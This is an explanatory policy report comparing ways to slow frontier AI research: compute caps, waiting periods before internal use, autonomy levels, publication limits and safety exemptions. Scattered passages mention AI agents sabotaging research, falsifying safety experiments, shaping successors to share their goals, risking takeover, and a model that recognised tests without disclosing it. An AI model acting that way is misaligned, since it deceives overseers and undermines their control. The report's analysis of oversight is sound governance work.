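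A pure compute cap has a weakness, since researchers with few chips can still have ideas. Moving staff as well as chips would address this. But Fist and colleagues do not give numerical thresholds or say how strong the incentives would be. Their approach also requires inspectors to tell dangerous research from ordinary research, which is harder than measuring how much compute goes to customers.

A laboratory can take compute for more safety work from capabilities research or from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines both options in an economic model. Taking compute from capabilities research delays new capabilities, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. Taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Even so, with most of the extra safety work done early, safety research using compute taken from customers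 cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one version of the model and from 25% to 14% in another. Both results were within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research.

This result challenges the case for a cap, because it suggests that extra safety work might achieve most of the benefit without a slowdown. It depends on the model's assumptions about how well safety research works and how much service customers are willing to lose. The developer in the example would also find it hard to add that much safety work, because raising safety research from 4 units to 25 by taking compute only from customers would use up all 21 units that serve them. A company that spends two thirds of its compute on capabilities research would have to take much of the increase from that research.

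### Cap research now, or block dangerous models?

According to Lifland, Amodei prefers to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Research could otherwise continue, so society would give up fewer of AI's benefits. A company could also be allowed to go faster if it made its models safer, whereas a fixed cap gives it the same computing allowance however careful it is.

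In August, the AI Futures Project itself called a ceiling on risk its best guess at the ideal system, provided that competent assessors could run it. Such a ceiling would give companies a reason to choose safer designs, even inefficient ones, and to withdraw a model caught misbehaving. The group's example allowed each company about a 1% chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. Three companies at that level for 18 months would create a combined risk of about 42%. The group admitted that this is enormous, but in its example the risk from going at full speed was 75%.

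By the end of November, the group was arguing against relying on such judgments for now. Westover describes a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape control, and must stop development if it cannot. He thinks nobody currently knows how to make that case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgments while companies pressed them for approval, so dangerous models would probably pass. Regulators could also favor one company over another, which is harder under a single compute limit for everyone.

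Westover would object even if auditors could predict perfectly which deployments would cause harm. A company can invent methods that would be dangerous if others used them, and a thief could use them before the company had built any model worth blocking. He compares waiting for a dangerous model to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. He adds that a company's promise to stop later is hard to believe.

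Westover's criticism of risk assessment is persuasive given the dispute over Anthropic's research threshold. A cap avoids that dispute but has to start before anyone knows whether it is necessary. If it began too early, it would delay useful research for little benefit. Westover accepts that a pause can last too long, though he raises this as an objection to safety cases, which a company might be unable to produce for years.

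The two sides agree on more than their argument suggests. Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, though he doubts how well it would judge them. He and Amodei both like waiting periods before a new model may do AI research. In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as similar to waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later.

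OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested another kind of limit, based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. This would limit pretraining by a measurable standard, without requiring an argument over each model's dangers. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider the idea worthwhile but weaker than other ways of slowing down. Pachocki notes that it misses progress outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues add that a developer could game it, for instance with a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was.

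### A training ban compared with a compute cap

A compute cap covers more of the research process than a training ban. It limits experiments, data generation and research agents as well as training, so better methods accumulate more slowly. A training ban is stricter about the largest runs, because under a 15% cap a developer with enough chips could still train a successor model by putting its whole allowance into one run. The layered design therefore includes a limit on single runs. The 100% rule doesn't need that limit because it leaves no compute for training.

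Lifland argues that even a training ban requires a full account of a company's chips, because inspectors must rule out a run on hardware they have not seen. That brings the difficulty of checking a ban closer to that of checking a compute cap, though the cap still looks harder. A frontier training run occupies thousands of connected chips for weeks, while a developer could break a cap through thousands of small jobs, each of which might pass for product development or customer service.

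The smallest allowances may be impossible to verify. Dean and Larsen estimate on their proposal's website that strong audits could keep errors to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. If this means 6% of total compute, a developer with a 5% allowance could more than double its research without detection. The same error would matter less under a 15% cap. Under the 100% rule, auditors would not have to separate permitted from forbidden research, but they would still have to check that the customers were genuine.

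A training ban still lets safety researchers run small experiments, while a strict compute cap stops them unless the law makes an exception. A cap also shifts more chips to serving customers, which brings in revenue and spreads the benefits of existing models but exposes more jobs to automation.

Progress could jump when either measure ends. After a training ban, developers would have a stock of untested methods ready for the next large run. They would have fewer new methods after a cap, but far more chips to move back into research. In the example, ending the 100% rule would free up to 93 units, compared with the 64 that the developer used for capabilities research before the pause. Regulators could reduce the jump by raising the research allowance in steps.

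## Limiting which models may do research and how independently they work

A government could also let training and experiments continue but restrict the AI systems that carry out the research. It could keep a developer's newest models out of this work for a time, or limit what any model may do without a person's approval. Both restrictions target the feedback loop in which each model helps build a better one. Neither takes chips away from researchers, so research would go on with older models or more human involvement.

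### Proposed waiting periods

In his November plan for legislation, Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days between finishing a much stronger model and using it to improve future ones. An agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. He wants to distinguish routine automation, such as having AI write code that filters data, from a chain of models that build their own successors without human understanding.

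Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It applies to each model that advances the frontier and covers only research meant to improve the capabilities of future models, so staff may use a new model for safety research and other work right away.

In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a much longer wait, under which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could do or assist with AI research. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them in their own research, so society would see new abilities before they sped up the next round of development. The rule would also delay the arrival of models capable enough to sabotage research or shape their successors to share their goals. The group would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if companies exploited them.

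A related option is a freeze, which sets a fixed level of capability and bars any model above it from AI research. The permitted models do not keep improving, as they would under a waiting period. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could maintain a freeze on its own only if the level were fairly high.

### A design for the rule

The most detailed procedure comes from annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. It works as follows:

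1. The developer regularly saves checkpoints during training and picks some for testing.
2. It sends an auditor a hash of each one, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights. This starts the clock.
3. For a fixed number of calendar days, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing, although they may continue to train it.
4. When the time is up, the developer may use the checkpoint throughout the company.
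5. In an emergency, the auditor may release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, for example if a harmful model is already causing damage and a newly patched model could counter it. A standards body or the legislature then confirms or revokes the decision.

The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear only in long tasks or when many agents work together. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so a developer could not register one model and then use another. The auditor also doesn't need a copy of the weights, which are a company's most valuable secret.

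The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any checkpoint in it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Amodei's version applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities" but leaves the baseline undefined. If the baseline were always the previous model, a developer could avoid the wait indefinitely by making a series of small upgrades. Weak models would be exempt, and developers that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

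annawang considered blocking the training of the next checkpoint as well, but rejected the idea. Developers would then have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and they would accumulate untested methods while they waited.

Fourteen days is probably too short for testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Fourteen calendar days contain only 10 business days. A developer could make up some of the difference by testing earlier checkpoints, if they behaved much like the final one.

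### Should the public get the model first?

The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the waiting period but would add the condition that a developer cannot use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Patel expects experience from public use to help companies improve alignment.

The obvious objection to releasing a powerful model is that people could misuse it. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarizes Patel's reply that a company unable to release a model safely should certainly not let it build a stronger one, because that is riskier. This argument works well for misalignment but less well for misuse, since a model that can find software flaws might be dangerous if criminals could use it but fairly safe in a closed research cluster.

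Patel's condition would also need broader wording. It stops a developer from using its own model to build a successor, but a competitor could use that model for research as soon as it is released. In comparing the options, elifland and romeo distinguish internal-only waiting periods from uniform ones, which also cover models a company gets from other developers. Only a uniform rule would prevent a model's developer from falling behind its own customers.

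Delaying only public release would be counterproductive, because the developer could keep using a model that nobody outside the company had seen. *Beware delaying public deployment* therefore warns against delaying release unless companies also delay development and internal use.

### A worked timeline

During a 60-day wait, the developer continues its research with its previous model, so it loses only the extra speed that the new model would have provided.

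Suppose, for illustration, that each new model would take researchers 360 days to build without AI. Model A doubles their speed, so they finish model B in 180 days. Models B, C, D and E then raise the speed to 3, 4, 6 and 12 times the original.

| Model | Day finished without a wait | Day finished with a 60-day wait | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 180 | 180 | 0 days |
| C | 300 | 320 | 20 days |
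| D | 390 | 425 | 35 days |
| E | 450 | 505 | 55 days |
| F | 480 | 565 | 85 days |

Work on model C starts on day 180. For the first 60 days the company has only model A, so it gets through 120 of the 360 days of work. With model B, the other 240 take 80 days, and model C is ready on day 320 instead of day 300. In general:

days lost per model = length of wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

The formula holds as long as the wait is no longer than the time needed to build the next model with the older one. The four waits add up to 240 days but delay model F by only 85. A 14-day wait would delay it by about 20 days. Assuming model A was already old enough to use, a nine-month wait would delay model F by 240 days, because the company would often have to work with a model two generations behind its best.

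The more a new model improves on the last one, the more is lost by imposing a waiting period, so the loss is small if AI progress is slow and large if it is explosive. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage of the rule, since people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose it.

### Estimates of the delay

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's simulation. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Both delays are more than twice as long as the wait, probably because AI speeds up research far more on the way to superintelligence than in the example above, and because a little time is lost at every step.

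Lifland used the same simulation to estimate delays to two earlier milestones: the full automation of AI research by a Superhuman AI Researcher and the arrival of Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

| Wait | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland assumed the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. A law that covered only major new models would delay progress less. The two analyses broadly agree, but both depend on the same simulation, so this is weak confirmation.

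Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed wait would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. If the delay remained about twice as long as the wait, gaining a year would require a wait of roughly six months. Amodei's plan would let an agency set a wait that long, but the agency would have to act before the fastest period of progress ended.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14-day experiment using simpler arithmetic. If Anthropic goes through six more generations of models before it can no longer stop its AI, and makes no progress during each wait, the waits would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers even this too generous, and the simulation supports him with an estimate less than half as long. He also objects to Anthropic's condition that it will adopt the 60-to-90-day wait only if its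 competitors do. In his view, a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever others do.

Häggström is right that a 14-day wait gains very little time. Anthropic calls the experiment a small first step, and Lifland sees some value in practicing the technique. If Anthropic repeats the wait for every new model, it may gain more time than it would from its six-week training delay, which gains two to three days in the simulation.

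### Waiting periods compared with compute caps

A compute cap appears to gain more time than the wait Amodei proposes. Larsen and Dean estimated that a 15% cap would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year, while a wait of 60 to 90 days is estimated to delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI by 3.5 to 5 months. The milestones differ somewhat, and a fairer comparison would use a longer wait. elifland and romeo think caps and waiting periods are close enough in value that supporters should push for whichever is politically easier. Their post partly replies to Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who would rather block internal use of new models than move compute.

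The AI Futures Project found that its nine-month rule allows faster progress than its compute minimums while AI is fairly weak, and slower progress once AI is more capable, which is when the group most wants extra time. But researchers could still use the models they already had when a waiting period began, so a government that wanted an immediate slowdown would need a cap.

If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, today's newest models add less speed than METR's figures suggest, and a company would lose less by waiting to use them. The case for a waiting period would get stronger as AI's share of the work grew.

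To check a waiting period, an auditor can use a dated hash to confirm when a model existed, but not whether anyone used it too early. Lifland argues that proving nobody did would take verified records of the company's computing power, as with a training ban. Auditors would also have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

Lifting a 60-day wait would probably cause a smaller jump in progress than lifting a cap. Researchers would get models up to 60 days newer, while lifting a strict cap could return most of a company's chips to research at once.

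### Levels of autonomy

A waiting period controls which model does the research but not how independently it works. After the wait, a company could let hundreds of copies run experiments with nobody watching. In 2024, a group of scientists including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, proposed as a red line that AI should never improve itself or another AI unless people explicitly approved the work and took part in it. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, pointed out that nobody had made clear what would count as meaningful approval.

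A law would need levels that an inspector could recognize from a company's records. Four would probably be enough:

| Level | What the AI system may do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests | Propose ideas and write code | Run the code and all experiments |
| Acts with approval | Change code and run experiments, one approved step at a time | Read and approve each step |
| Runs experiments alone | Plan, run and interpret experiments within a budget | Choose the question and the budget, and judge the results |
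| Directs other agents | Divide up a project, start other agents and check their work | Set the goal and judge the outcome |

Anthropic has gone from the lowest level of independence in 2023 to the highest today, where agents hand work to other agents. A law that let agents take only approved steps would undo several years of changes in how the company works, while one that let them run experiments on their own would mainly stop them from managing each other.

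### What a law could cap

Regulators could set numerical limits within a level, but some would be easier to evade than others. A limit on task length, such as four hours without human review, is simple to write, but a faster model does more in four hours, and an agent could leave notes that let another agent continue its work. A limit on the number of agents has a similar weakness, because one fast agent can do the work of several slow ones.

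Compute per task is a better measure of how much work an agent has done, but the rule would have to count everything the agent starts. If each task may use 100 chip-hours and an agent launches 50 others with the same allowance, the project can use 5,000 more chip-hours without any task exceeding its limit. In the records that Larsen and Dean propose, each research job would list the agent that started it and any jobs or agents it started in turn. An auditor could then follow the chain from a person to the last agent and add up the compute they used.

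A ban on agents launching training runs would be the easiest of these limits to check, because each launch is a distinct event and records of it would also show who or what started the run. Agents could still write the code and prepare the data, but a person would have to start the run. This would be a safeguard only if that person understood what the run would do.

### Whether human approval means anything

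At the speed agents now work, step-by-step approval would be a formality. Suppose a researcher supervises 20 agents, each of which asks for permission every 10 minutes. The researcher would get 120 requests an hour and have at most 30 seconds for each. If a proper review of a proposed experiment takes 15 minutes, the researcher can do four an hour, so each agent can ask only once every five hours.

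Approving larger pieces of work gives people time to read, but it leaves the agent unchecked for long stretches. OpenAI has noted that once an agent works for hours or days, approving single actions no longer reveals what it is trying to do. A more realistic rule would have a person approve the plan for each experiment and software enforce limits on computing power, running time and network access. The agent would need new approval to exceed those limits, and people would read a random sample of its work afterward.

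Reviewers would be tempted to ask another AI system to summarize each request. Their approval would then depend on that system's honesty, and it might share the faults of the system they were reviewing. Clymer and colleagues advise developers not to rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. A law could name the person responsible for each approval, limit how many approvals one person may give in a day, and require that person to explain the experiment to an inspector on request. Inspectors could also plant flawed requests and count how many the reviewers caught.

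A law that enforced real review would slow research considerably. At four reviews an hour, 100 researchers could approve at most 3,200 plans in an eight-hour day, however many agents were waiting. The company could hire more reviewers, but few people have the necessary expertise, and those who do are usually researchers the company needs for other work.

How much this matters depends on whether human judgment remains scarce. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) proposes slowing AI development by requiring human accountability and understanding. It adapts the AI Futures Project's model to include the time researchers spend overseeing agents. In the main version, AI improves slowly at judging whether a good test score reflects real value, and without such a requirement, Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in February 2029. If AI improves at this as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes for research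 taste, the date moves to June 2027. In that case, people would soon contribute little to the research itself, so companies would have the strongest incentive to make human approval a formality just as the agents became most capable.

### Four minimum safeguards

Clymer and colleagues took a different approach from a cap. In April 2025, after a two-day workshop with 20 experts, they listed what developers should have in place as AI takes over research:

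- **Understanding.** Staff should thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models and why it believes they are safe, even when agents do most of the work.
- **Detection of misused compute.** The company should be able to notice if its agents start unauthorized training runs or do research on weapons of mass destruction.
- **Disclosure.** The company should quickly tell its government about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research.
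- **Security.** Neither people nor AI systems should be able to steal the company's critical software, including model weights.

Understanding and detection are due by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. By the paper's definition, a company reaches this point when giving up its agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. Disclosure and security are due by the time agents could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities (for example, within a year) with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

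Anthropic has probably passed the earlier threshold. If agents make employees more than twice as productive, losing the agents would reduce output more than losing half of the employees. Kwa estimates from code output that the productivity multiplier is above two, and Cotra estimates that the gain in labor is about tenfold.

These safeguards would not slow research much by themselves. Their main purpose is to stop agents from sabotaging the work, such as by falsifying safety experiments or planting harmful material in training data. An autonomy cap would still depend on some of them, because a company must be able to detect unauthorized training runs to enforce a ban on them.

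The paper describes its thresholds as aids to communication, not as triggers for action, so a legislature would have to turn them into enforceable definitions, and it would have little time. Clymer and colleagues warned that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so even a company that started when they published would not be ready before April 2027. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to fully automate AI research sometime that year.

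## Restricting publication of research results

Training bans, compute caps and waiting periods apply only to developers that a government can reach. But once a company or university publishes a better training method, anyone can use it, including developers in countries that have not joined the pause. For example, Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. A better method published during a pause would also weaken any fixed limit on training compute, because developers could train more capable models within it.

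### How much a published method is worth

Cotra's arithmetic treats better algorithms and more training compute as equal contributors to normal progress, but the value of an algorithm depends on how much compute its user has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that better algorithms made developers who kept enlarging their training runs tens of thousands of times more efficient. Smaller developers gained far less, because some of the most important methods save a larger share of compute in larger runs.

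*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. A simple formula with this property is:

capability = training compute × (algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller)

Suppose a new paper raises algorithm quality from 50 to 100, in arbitrary units. A developer with 100 units of compute doubles its capability from 5,000 to 10,000. A developer with 10 units already couldn't make full use of the older algorithms, so its capability stays at 100. Real methods are less extreme, but if they also tend to help large developers more, a publication rule matters mainly because it keeps results from large developers outside the pause, such as Chinese companies, and much less because it keeps them from hobbyists and most universities.

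*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have favored methods that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If a long pause stopped that growth, they might develop methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Publishing those methods would help almost everyone who trains models, including people doing so in secret on a few chips.

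### From free publication to a research ban

| Rule | Who gets the result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Free publication | Everyone, immediately | Developers outside the pause benefit at once |
| Delayed publication | Everyone, after a fixed time | Others may discover the method during the delay |
| Review before publication | Everyone, unless a reviewer objects | The reviewer has to predict what a method will lead to |
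| Restricted sharing | Named bodies, such as a government testing center | Any recipient can leak it |
| Ban on the research | Nobody, if the ban works | Much of the work needs few chips, so it is easy to hide |

Some companies already delay publication for commercial reasons. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back strategic papers on generative AI for six months. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer that relied entirely on papers published six months late would need about 1.7 times as much compute as one using current methods. But a US rule could not delay papers by Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which has described its training methods in detail.

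Restricted sharing is difficult to organize. In December 2011, a US advisory board recommended that two papers on making bird flu spread between mammals be published without the details needed to repeat the work. Officials could not find a workable way to give those details only to scientists who needed them. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, after both papers had been revised, and journals published them in full within months.

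The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty goes furthest, with a technical body that would sort restricted research into controlled work, which governments must monitor, and banned work, which they must prevent. The body could reclassify topics as the field changed. A ban takes effect before anyone has discovered the method, so there is nothing to leak. But it requires governments to supervise what researchers work on, including those who need only a laptop and a small budget.

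### Who would decide, and how

A company could review its own papers, but it would have a commercial reason to call its best methods dangerous and keep them secret. A government body such as CAISI, the US testing center, would be more neutral but would have to compete with the companies for experts. Under an international agreement, reviewers would have to read rival countries' most valuable research before deciding whether to suppress it.

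The number of papers to screen is manageable. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025. A first screening of 15 minutes per paper would take about 5,300 hours, or a year's work for three people. Most papers would need no further review.

The rest would be harder to judge. A reviewer could begin by asking how much less compute the method needs to reach the same result, and whether that saving grows in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* warns that methods whose savings grow with scale may look modest in small runs. Suppose a method cuts the compute required by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, and the factor grows by a fifth with each tenfold increase in size. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the factor would be about 2.7. A reviewer who tested only the smallest run would probably approve the paper. Tests at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP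 would show factors of 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6, which should prompt further review, though real measurements are noisier than this. The reviewing body would therefore need its own research compute, which a pause would have to exempt.

Some results are dangerous for other reasons. A method for training efficiently over slow internet connections might save no computation but would make it easier to split a forbidden training run among hidden sites. A method that improves existing open-weight models would also deserve more caution than one that works only when a developer trains a new model from scratch.

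Cryptography shows how much the difficulty of review varies. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with an AI model and published in July. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improves attacks on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that anyone can check the HAWK attack on a weaker version of the scheme by running the code for a few hours. The AES result is a speedup, so checking it takes more work. Even with a computer-checked proof, an expert has to confirm that the theorem states the right thing. Most advances in AI training are also speedups, and they rarely come with a proof.

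### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

Neither of the July attacks affected a system in use. During 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI tested unreleased models and independently discovered mathematical flaws in encryption that the internet relies on. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that these companies and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US National Security Agency (NSA) that they were progressing much faster than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

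On December 2, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The next day, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

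Reuters then reported that Google had paused too. Its anonymous sources, cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said Anthropic paused in October and Google in November. They also said the NSA was considering rules under which people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would get a first look at significant code-breaking results, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

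In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings, and that they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years early, but did not mention a pause.

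Their statement cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner who had objected to slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports withholding discoveries that threaten systems in use while people assess and fix the problem, but opposes slowing discovery itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed. Goldwasser also doubts that mathematical results will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

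The security expert Christopher Soghoian, another critic, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reported that industry figures and independent experts also said controls would harm national security. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, while Chinese models are, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more sympathetic and said the government was right to decide how such sensitive work is done and who sees the results.

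On December 8, the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). VandeHei had also found it unclear whether every company had paused. After a week of coverage, the public still had no text of an order, no definition of the restricted work and no end date. A mandatory pause would need all three, so this episode is a poor model for one, even if the NSA's concerns were justified.

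The argument for withholding results also works differently in AI research. A weakness in encryption becomes much less dangerous once people have replaced the affected systems, so secrecy can end then, although messages that spies have already copied stay exposed. No such fix exists for a better training method, so a government would have to choose another end date, such as the end of the pause or the completion of agreed safety work. On the other hand, secrecy hinders defenders less in AI, because few people need a new training method to protect themselves, whereas defenders do need to know which encryption to replace. Goldwasser's case for open testing is therefore weaker for AI methods, but her warning that others will make the same discoveries applies just as strongly.

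### The case against secrecy

Publications help outsiders see what companies are working on. If a paused company published a paper on a new training method, a regulator could ask when it ran the experiments. A secrecy rule would hide that evidence along with the dangerous details. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment already cause this problem.

Suddenly halting publication on a topic can also reveal its importance. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He concluded that their governments were trying to build a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program. A rule that blocked publication of one kind of AI paper could similarly show rivals which research is most promising. A regulator could reduce this risk by delaying a broad class of papers, but that would hold back more research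 that is harmless.

Secrecy also favors the largest companies, whose staff would keep sharing methods internally while academics lost access to them. Foreign researchers could lose even more. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it.

Publication restrictions would also hinder safety research, because it often uses the same methods as capabilities research. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI systems follow human intentions, and it later helped make chatbots commercially useful. A reviewer who blocked publication of the method would have slowed both safety and capabilities work. The AI Futures Project's proposal to make companies publish their safety work would conflict with the restrictions whenever a safety paper contained a training method useful for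 capabilities.

These sacrifices achieve little if the secrets leak anyway. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda for a possible halt, lists security for algorithmic secrets among the questions that still need work. Model weights are huge files whose movement a company can monitor, but an employee can explain a training method in a conversation or take it to a new job. With poor security, spies would still obtain the methods that a secrecy rule kept from honest outsiders.

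### What US law allows

An order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, the kind of limit on speech that US courts distrust most. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such an order.

The closest precedent for blocking publication of technical information is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). The magazine planned to print an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works, which the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as restricted from the moment someone creates it. A federal judge blocked the article, reasoning that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute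 to nuclear war. About six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court ruled on whether the injunction was constitutional.

A government would have a weaker case for banning AI papers than for banning the publication of bomb designs, because Congress has passed no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for AI and the harm from a training method is less direct. Congress could write such a law, but courts would probably want it to define the forbidden information narrowly. A review system would also need a short deadline and quick access to a judge, both of which the Supreme Court required of film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

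The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep an invention secret even if a private inventor made it without public money. When a defense agency objects to disclosure, the patent office can issue a secrecy order for up to a year and renew it. An inventor who violates the order can go to prison, and one who loses money because of it can claim compensation. But the law works through patent applications, so a company can avoid it by keeping a training method as a trade secret, and a researcher can avoid it by publishing without applying for a patent.

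Export controls are even less useful here, because they generally don't cover technology that is already public or fundamental research that its authors are free to publish. A company might need a license to send a controlled method privately to a foreign engineer, but not to post it online for everyone. In the 1990s, the government tried to apply export licensing to encryption code that a mathematician wanted to publish. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that this was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision.

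Restricting the research itself may be easier to defend than restricting papers about it, because a limit on experiments or chips regulates conduct. Limits on publication may also be easier to defend when researchers have agreed to them. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced an agreement that required a former CIA officer to submit his writing for review, even though the government did not claim that his book contained classified information. The clearances that the NSA is reportedly considering could work similarly, since people usually sign secrecy agreements to get them. Such a system could cover much of the staff at a few frontier companies, but an academic who had not signed an agreement could still publish the same method.

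## Exempting safety research

Most proposals for a pause allow safety research, which covers making AI systems behave as intended, detecting when they don't, and limiting the damage. Amodei's waiting period, for example, bars a new model only from work that would make future models more capable. The 70/25/5 division reserves a quarter of a company's compute for safety. The main exception is the full pause, under which every working chip serves customers.

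Safety research is exempt partly because a slowdown does not make AI safe by itself. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists three things that safe development depends on: progress in safety methods, the ability to judge risk, and the ability to hold capabilities back. A pause provides only the last of these. Some proposals also require safety work before a pause can end. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme for frontier developers, companies stop certain research whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and they resume only after studying the danger and putting precautions in place.

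The exemption is also the largest loophole, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work. Under its 70/25/5 division, a company that used a fifth of its 25% safety share for capabilities research would double the 5% it was allowed. If it used half, it would have three and a half times its allowance.

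### Sorting three projects

Training a model to follow instructions more reliably is a central goal of alignment research, since an agent that ignores its user's limits is dangerous. Customers also pay for this reliability. In 2022, OpenAI used human feedback to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and people preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Better instruction-following would make research agents more productive too, so a regulator should count such a project as capabilities research, whatever the team's motives.

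Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is easier to exempt. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, in ordinary words, and the other learns to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards accurate reconstruction. It does not require the descriptions to be true, but they became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognized a test but did not mention this in its output.

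This work produces a tool for reading a model and does little to improve the model itself. However, it requires reinforcement learning on copies of a frontier model, which counts as training under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. An exemption would therefore have to cover some training as well as analysis, and require the company to use the trained copies only for interpretation.

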